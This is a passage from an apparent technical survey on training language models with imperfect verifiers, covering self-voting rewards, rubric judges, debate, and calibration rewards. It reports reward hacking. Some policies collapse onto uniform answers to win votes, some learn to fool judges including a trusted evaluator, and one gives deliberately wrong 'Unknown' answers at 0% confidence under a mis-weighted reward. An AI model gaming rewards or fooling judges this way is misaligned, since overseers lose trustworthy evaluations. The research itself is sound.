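Leaks are a larger threat to this kind of training than wrong verdicts. A news article with the wrong date can reveal the outcome, so Turtel and colleagues had another model look for such articles in the test questions. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. The question "Will the minister resign before 2030?" can be settled early only if the minister resigns, so a set of already settled questions contains too many yeses. They therefore kept only test questions originally due to close by the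 time they built the dataset. They also trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcome.

Training reduced the average squared error on 1,265 later questions from 0.215 to 0.190, with seven forecasts per question combined into one. o1 scored 0.202, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In simulated betting of one share per question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. This suggests the trained model's forecasts contained some information that the prices did not reflect, even though the prices were more accurate overall.

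These forecasts came from headlines that the researchers had retrieved, so training didn't teach the model to look for evidence. In *FutureWorld* (2026), the model runs its own searches and trains on a rolling stream of live questions. Future outcomes can't leak, but the developer has to wait for them. This makes training practical for questions about next month's elections but almost useless for questions about the climate in 2080, and success at forecasting elections doesn't show that a model can forecast the climate.

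A developer could extend the method to history and medicine by withholding a document or trial result and rewarding the model for predicting it. The model must not have already read about it, which is hard to guarantee for anything well known.

### Rewarding answers that agree

When no outcome is available, a policy can label questions by voting on its own answers. It writes several answers to a question, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches the label receives a reward. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

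The two figures are compatible because wrong answers often differ from one another. Suppose all ten answers to a question are wrong, two of them are 12, and the other eight are all different. The label is 12, so the two answers that match it are wrongly rewarded. The other eight correctly get no reward, so 80% of the rewards are right. If all the rewards are right whenever the label is, the overall figure of 92% implies that about 87% were right on questions with a wrong label.

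Despite that high accuracy, the rewards are harmful, because the only answers rewarded on this question are wrong. Training makes 12 more common, and once all ten answers say 12, none of the rewards is correct. The policy's increasing consistency makes the rewards less accurate. In one long training run in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

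If voting only made each question's leading answer more common, the policy would end up right on every question where that answer was right to begin with. This can improve accuracy substantially. Voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, although the model may have seen those problems before. But in another study, the leading answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

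Longer runs can end far below that limit. In a study of rewards that a policy computes from its own output, every version eventually collapsed, and the most stable ones lasted about 1,000 steps. In another case, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. One possible reason is that a policy can win every vote by giving the same answer to every question.

Average scores can also hide the damage. Across three models, the policies stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed the same or improved. They became more reliable on problems they could already solve and no longer found the occasional right answer to others.

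*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method based on consistency between statements. Llama-2-7B wrote statements, then wrote others that each one implied or contradicted. The model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a program chose the most probable set of true-or-false labels that contained no contradiction.

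Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to "Meiji was Japan's last emperor", 30% to its implication that Japan has had no emperor since, and 90% to a contradictory statement, that Hirohito reigned later. Accepting the first claim means accepting the implication and rejecting the statement about Hirohito, which scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. Rejecting the first claim allows the more probable verdict on each of the others, which scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. The program therefore rejects the first claim, even though the model gave it a probability of 60%.

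Training on the chosen verdicts raised accuracy on CREAK, a set of claims about people and things, from 71.7% to 83.5% without human labels. Accuracy reached 77.5% without the consistency step. Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simpler version improves the model's answer to a question if its answers to related questions are right often enough and seeing a right one sufficiently raises its chance of answering correctly. For example, if at least 80% of the related answers are right, the average increase must be at least a quarter. A widespread misconception can make too many of the related answers wrong, and the method can't detect false beliefs through contradictions if they are consistent with each other.

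### A wrong verdict and a wrong rubric

For essays or medical advice, developers often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a judge model decide which criteria an answer meets. The judge can make a mistake, such as crediting an answer for telling the patient to see a doctor when it doesn't. Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, the rubric can omit something important, so an answer that recommends a dangerous dose could still meet every criterion.

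Gupta and Joshi describe a study that separates the effect of wrong verdicts from that of incomplete rubrics. Measured against a panel of leading models, a weak judge had α = 10.3% and β = 6.8% on medical criteria, which gives a J of 0.83. During training, however, the share of newly credited criteria that had been credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, this share did not grow. Yet when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge had dealt with the wrong verdicts, but the policy was still learning to satisfy a rubric that left out much of what makes an answer good.

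Training works better with better rubrics. In another study, a policy trained on rubrics written with access to reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. Incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, while reversing the criteria cut them from 23.4 to 2.9.

A developer can look for wrong verdicts by having people recheck individual criteria. To find a wrong rubric, people have to compare whole answers without seeing the rubric. A stronger judge can't entirely replace these people, because a policy may learn to fool that judge too. In one experiment, policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the separate, more trusted judge meant to evaluate them, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

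### Debate and peer prediction

Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the models. Two debaters argue for opposite answers and present evidence, and the judge states a confidence in each answer. Reinforcement learning rewards each debater according to the judge's confidence in its side. A debater that makes a false claim risks having the other expose it. The judge can leave a question at 50–50 and doesn't have to settle every one, but the verdicts it does reach are meant to be correct.

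*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described a test in which people played all the roles. Debaters had read a long story, while judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted. Judges eventually answered about 84% of the questions correctly, roughly 10 points more than when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer. Debates were also about a third shorter. But even after months of practice, judges were confidently wrong on 6–7% of questions.

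In early experiments with Claude 2 in both roles, training made the debaters more persuasive and the judge more accurate. A trained debater gained about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent to winning 64% of debates against an untrained one. This is some evidence that better arguments do more to reveal the truth than to deceive.

Both experiments used questions with known answers, and the debaters had read the story that contained them. The experiments therefore test whether debate can convey what a debater knows, not whether it can settle questions that nobody knows the answer to. If the evidence on a plague's death toll is missing, an honest debate should end near 50–50. Bowman also pointed out that some correct answers may need arguments too long for any person to follow, and that judges may have blind spots that no training removes.

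Peer prediction uses no judge. Two models answer independently, and each is rewarded when they agree on the same question and penalized when its answer to one question matches the other's answer to an unrelated question. Suppose the models label claims "likely" or "unlikely" and, when both answer honestly, agree on 80% of claims. If they use each label half of the time, their answers to unrelated questions match 50% of the time, so honest answers earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average. If both always answer "likely", they earn 1 − 1 = 0. The penalty therefore removes the incentive that majority voting creates to give the same answer to every question.

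But if both models label every long claim "likely" and half of the claims are long, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than they would score with honest labels. Peer prediction rewards whatever the models have in common, and language models share many of their mistakes. It is safer when the two models have different evidence and can't coordinate on an irrelevant cue.

### How well models judge research proposals

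Choosing between research proposals involves most of these difficulties at once, because the results don't exist yet and researchers disagree about what matters. For *TASTE*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten AI safety researchers, four per prompt, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Afterward, agreement was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of those labels. A more common measure, which requires a second researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

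The tested models scored between 41% and 60%. The best, Claude Fable 5, improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Every other model's score was within the range that guessing could produce. Models made some of their errors because they paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt.

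With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources, such as web search, to form a considered opinion. The labels record which project researchers preferred, so a model that disagreed could in principle be right about which would succeed.

Still, a developer who used one of these models to reward proposals would get very little signal. If a judge is right on 60% of pairs whichever proposal is better, its J is 0.2. Some judges are too lenient even to be useful as filters. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones, so its J was about 0.05. A more aggressive prompt raised its J to 0.30, but the judge then rejected a quarter of the sound proposals.

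Another approach is to compare models' proposals with what researchers later do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weaker. The measure could still penalise an idea for being ahead of its time.

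*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) uses later publications to train a model. Three reviewers compared the model's proposals with alternatives. They were unanimous on only 5–12% of pairs when the alternative was derived from a published paper, and on 27–32% when it came from a model that had only been prompted. Expert labels seem to work best when the difference in quality is large, but developers need them least in those cases.

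### How far a little outside checking goes

A few reliable verdicts can stop a policy from reinforcing its own mistakes. In one system in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the policy chooses an answer by voting, and the answer earns a reward only if a program can translate it into Lean and prove it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with a full answer key.

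Even a poor verifier can help if the developer limits its influence. In another study, only 25–39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were right. When researchers used its verdicts to give some votes more weight, the policy beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. When they instead discarded every answer the verifier rejected, the results got worse. Correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejected could no longer win the vote, as they could under weighting.

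Labels also correct more errors when the developer chooses which problems to label. In the study mentioned earlier, correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse only when the researchers targeted which problems to label. Suppose the policy's leading answer is wrong on 250 of 1,000 problems. Labels for 200 random problems would correct about 50 of these. If the developer can identify 300 suspicious problems that include 200 of the wrong ones, labeling 200 of those 300 at random would correct about 133.

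These experiments used problems that someone could answer. When a question is open for lack of evidence, the developer can only label settled questions in the same field and hope the model learns which evidence to trust. For example, labels from a few well-dated excavations might help a model judge other claims about the same period. Disputes about values have no correct labels for the developer to train on.

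### When to train on the disagreement itself

The recorded discussions for *TASTE* show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

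These disagreements belong in the training data only if they persist after both sides have seen the same evidence and agreed on what the words mean. Misreadings should be corrected first, and later experiments may settle differences about facts. For the disagreements that remain, a majority vote would teach the model that the larger side is correct, when the vote shows only that more people hold that view.

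One way to train on a question that no verifier can settle is to record each position as a statement by the people who hold it, along with their reasons. Another is to ask the model what share of a named group holds each view and reward it for coming close to a survey's result. That estimate can be checked even when the underlying question is about values, though the survey is itself a fallible verifier. If six of ten surveyed researchers prefer one proposal, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider field runs from 31% to 83%, even if the ten are a random sample.

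The developer also has to keep the question of what people believe separate from the question of what is true in training. A model rewarded for predicting opinion will learn what people believe, including their misconceptions. If the training data gives "60% of historians think so" as the answer to "is it so?", the model learns to report its checkers' opinions as the truth. Where the evidence clearly favours one side, as it does on whether vaccines cause autism, a survey of public opinion is no reason to train the model to treat the matter as open.

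## Teaching a model to state its uncertainty

When a model isn't sure of an answer, it can decline to give one or state how likely the answer is to be right. The usual reward in RLVR discourages declining and doesn't encourage stating a probability. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, an answer with a probability p of being right gets p on average, while "I don't know" always gets 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with p = 1/365, has a higher expected reward than declining.

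In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower before because it declined more questions, not because it knew less.

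### Charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (their 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. A threshold of 0.9 makes an error cost 9 points, and a threshold of zero restores ordinary scoring. The question has to include the threshold because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been told about.

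Telling existing models the penalty for a wrong answer does not make them decline often enough. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is the score for declining every question.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also got poor results from training directly on the penalty. They drew a random threshold for each question, put it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model mostly failed to adjust to the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty. They got better results when the model stated a confidence with every answer and a program could then compare that confidence with any threshold.

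### Scoring a stated probability

To train a model to state its confidence, a developer needs a score that the model can't improve by exaggerating or by false modesty. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The best-known example is the Brier score, (c − y)², which Turtel and colleagues used to reward forecasts. Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

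p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on c, and that term is smallest when c = p. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between c and y, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would teach it to claim certainty.

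The Brier score is closely related to the threshold penalty. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 2t − 1, which also makes answering worthwhile only above t. If a program answers whenever c is at least t, and we average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one −c². Both cases fit

2cy − c² = y − (c − y)²,

which is 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. Wu and colleagues used this as their reward. It covers every threshold at once, so the model doesn't need to learn a separate policy for each.

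### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues had already arrived at the same reward from the theory of scoring rules. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains why the correctness term is needed. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, the expected reward is

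p² − (c − p)².

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true probability.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Before training, they removed some of the paragraphs needed. The model reasoned about each question, answered it, analysed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

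| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model predicting confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, while the combined reward halved the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward still had a large error of 0.21 on other datasets, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

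Calibration learned in one subject seems to transfer to others to some extent. Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, where its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. They describe calibration as a skill independent of factual knowledge and note that the result is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. However, the small model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so with an error of 0.46, its stated confidence probably still averaged about 50%.

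If the Brier penalty has too much weight relative to the correctness reward, a model can get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) doubled the weight of the penalty. A model that has probability p of being right and states that confidence then expects a reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets a reward of zero, so it is the better choice on hard questions. On a version of HotpotQA, a small Qwen model trained this way reached 53% accuracy on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when trained for correctness only. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems and barely changed on another. Some answers were just "Unknown" with a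 confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward avoids this incentive only if it is, apart from constants, a weighted average of threshold scores.

Even with equal weights, a right answer stated with 0% confidence gets the same reward as a wrong one stated with 0%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools, therefore tests a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce confidence values that the model never states, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A model that always claims 90% or more can't learn that 30% would have scored better. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated number with a readout that training can adjust directly.

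The Brier term may not be essential either. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for how many questions the model can answer within a set error tolerance. Once that reward was in place, removing the Brier term had little effect or even helped.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler approach gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the threshold penalty at t = 0.5. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it with GRPO.

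Suppose two of eight answers are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is −0.25, so declining scores above average and becomes more likely. The same happens whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. If declining scores the same as a wrong answer, it falls below average whenever at least one answer in the group is right, so training discourages it even on questions the model usually gets wrong.

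The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model answered from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned to decline questions it never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Three outcomes | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

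Ordinary reinforcement learning eliminated abstention. The share of questions the model answered correctly rose by 4.6 percentage points, and the share it answered incorrectly rose by 10.2. Damani and colleagues cite similar evidence from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

The last two rows show that counting refusals isn't enough to judge this kind of training. Both models declined nearly half of the questions, but the model fine-tuned on examples of declining was no more accurate on the questions it answered than the untrained model. The model trained with three outcomes had learned which questions to decline.

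Three-outcome training can lower the number of correct answers when the model could have found more of them. With retrieved documents to read, the model got 44.4% right after three-outcome training and 52.2% after right-or-wrong training, but its error rate was 18.8% rather than 47.7%. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines the two approaches for this setting by letting the model decline and applying a Brier penalty to the answers it gives.

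### Calibrated to the verifier

All these rewards depend on a verdict about whether the answer was right. If the verifier makes random errors, it accepts an answer with probability

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + Jp.

The Brier score is then best when the stated confidence equals q, so the model learns to state the probability that the verifier will accept its answer rather than the probability that the answer is true. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, J is 0.85. The model then learns to state 0.865 when the true probability is 0.90, and 0.27 when it is 0.20. It never learns to state a confidence below 0.10 or above 0.95.

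The distortion is much larger with a poor verifier. The judge model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones would teach a model to state 34% confidence in an answer that is certainly wrong. A model trained with three outcomes should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, but this judge would teach it to answer when that chance is above 33%. With a threshold of 90%, the model would never answer, because the judge would accept even a certainly right answer only 84% of the time.

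With random errors, a developer who knows the rates can undo this by calculating

p = (q − α) ÷ J,

which turns 0.865 back into 0.90 and 0.27 back into 0.20. The correction can also go into the reward. In the form 2cy − c², correctness appears only once and isn't squared, so the corrected verdict from before, (verdict − α) ÷ J, can replace y. The average reward is then exactly what a perfect verifier would give.

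Neither version works if the error rates differ by topic and the developer knows only the average. Suppose β is 5% everywhere, but α is 0% for chemistry and 20% for history, with an average of 10%. For answers with a true probability of 20%, the model learns to state 19% in chemistry and 35% in history. Correcting with the average rates changes these to 11% and 29%. The correction makes the nearly accurate chemistry figure much too low, and the history figure is still too high.

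The worst case is a verifier that accepts a popular misconception and rejects the right answer. Then α is 100% for the misconception, β is 100% for the right answer, and q = 1 − p. A model that gives a 5% chance to the claim that broken mirrors bring bad luck would learn to state 95%. The correctness term would also reward it for giving that answer.

A developer who tests calibration with the same verifier won't see any of this, because the stated confidence will match the verifier's verdicts. Measuring calibration to the truth requires a gold set. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show a related problem in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They tested seven ways of judging correctness and found that comparisons between confidence measures are distorted when answer length influences both the judgement and the confidence measure. Judge models were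 the least affected by length.

Few studies address calibration training under noisy verdicts. The main experiments on verifier noise, such as those by Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues, measured only task performance. Research on calibration mostly treats the verdicts as correct. Damani and colleagues judged HotpotQA answers by exact string matching, which may reject a right answer that is worded differently, so their error of 0.03 describes how well the model predicted a string match. Tan and colleagues list the effect of noise on stated confidence as an open limitation. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model for calibration with known rates of α and β and then compares its confidence with the truth. The experiment would be easy to run, since a developer could flip a known share of correct verdicts and check whether the model states 27% when it should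 state 20%.

### Passing on the verifier's own doubt

A verifier often has more information than its verdict conveys. A hard label records only whether the verifier accepted an answer, while a soft label records the probability it gave to the answer being right. Suppose a judge model gives a probability of 70% to each of 100 similar answers, and 70 of them are right. If the judge accepts everything above 50%, the hard labels are all 1, and a model trained on them learns to state 100%. A model trained on the soft labels learns to state 70%.

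This works only if the judge's probabilities are right on average for each kind of answer. If the judge is 95% confident in its history answers but only 60% of them are right, the model will learn to be overconfident about history too. In reinforcement learning, the policy may also learn to give wrong answers that the judge rates highly, as it can with hard labels.

Soft labels based on the verifier's average error rates can make a model's stated confidence less accurate than hard labels would. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, 70% of them true, with α = 10% and β = 20%, an accepted statement was true 95% of the time and a rejected one 34% of the time. Suppose a developer used 0.95 and 0.34 as labels. Among statements with a 20% probability of being true, the verifier would accept 24%, so the labels would average 0.49 and the model would learn to state 49%. With hard labels, it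 would have learned to state 24%. The soft labels pull every confidence towards 70% because they are averages over all 1,000 statements. A useful soft label has to reflect evidence about the particular answer.

There is also no direct evidence comparing the two kinds of label for calibration. The closest result, described by Gupta and Joshi, is that a weak tool-based verifier helped when used to weight votes but not when used as a filter. That experiment concerned accuracy rather than calibration, and the weights weren't probabilities.

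### Whether hedging makes a model less useful

A model that declines to answer too often is of little use, and a developer might reasonably fear that customers will prefer a more confident competitor. Kalai and colleagues' tests of four leading models from February 2026 give some idea of what is lost when a model is more cautious. They first asked the SimpleQA questions without mentioning any penalty, then had each model answer twice and decline if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table is derived from their published scores.

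| Model | Declined | Accuracy when it answered | Declined, with consistency check | Accuracy when it answered, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 72% | 30% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% | 44% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 51% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 55% | 46% | 63% |

Three of the four models almost never declined to answer, even though two of those three were wrong about half the time. Per 100 questions, the check removed 10 to 32 wrong answers and lost 3 to 13 right ones. For GPT-5, it removed 30 wrong answers and lost 7 right ones, so it was worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini, it removed 19 and lost 10, so a wrong answer would have to do about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The questions were obscure, and newer models have replaced all four, so these rates don't describe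 everyday use today.

The objection is therefore right about some uses. Someone trying to remember a film's title may want every guess, but someone checking a lift's load limit does not. A model that states its confidence serves both better than one that always declines when unsure, because it still gives the answer and lets the user or the software around the model decide how much confidence is enough. But a stated confidence is easy to ignore. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and still have a perfect calibration score. They suggest that it may be better to withhold the answer from users who disregard such warnings.
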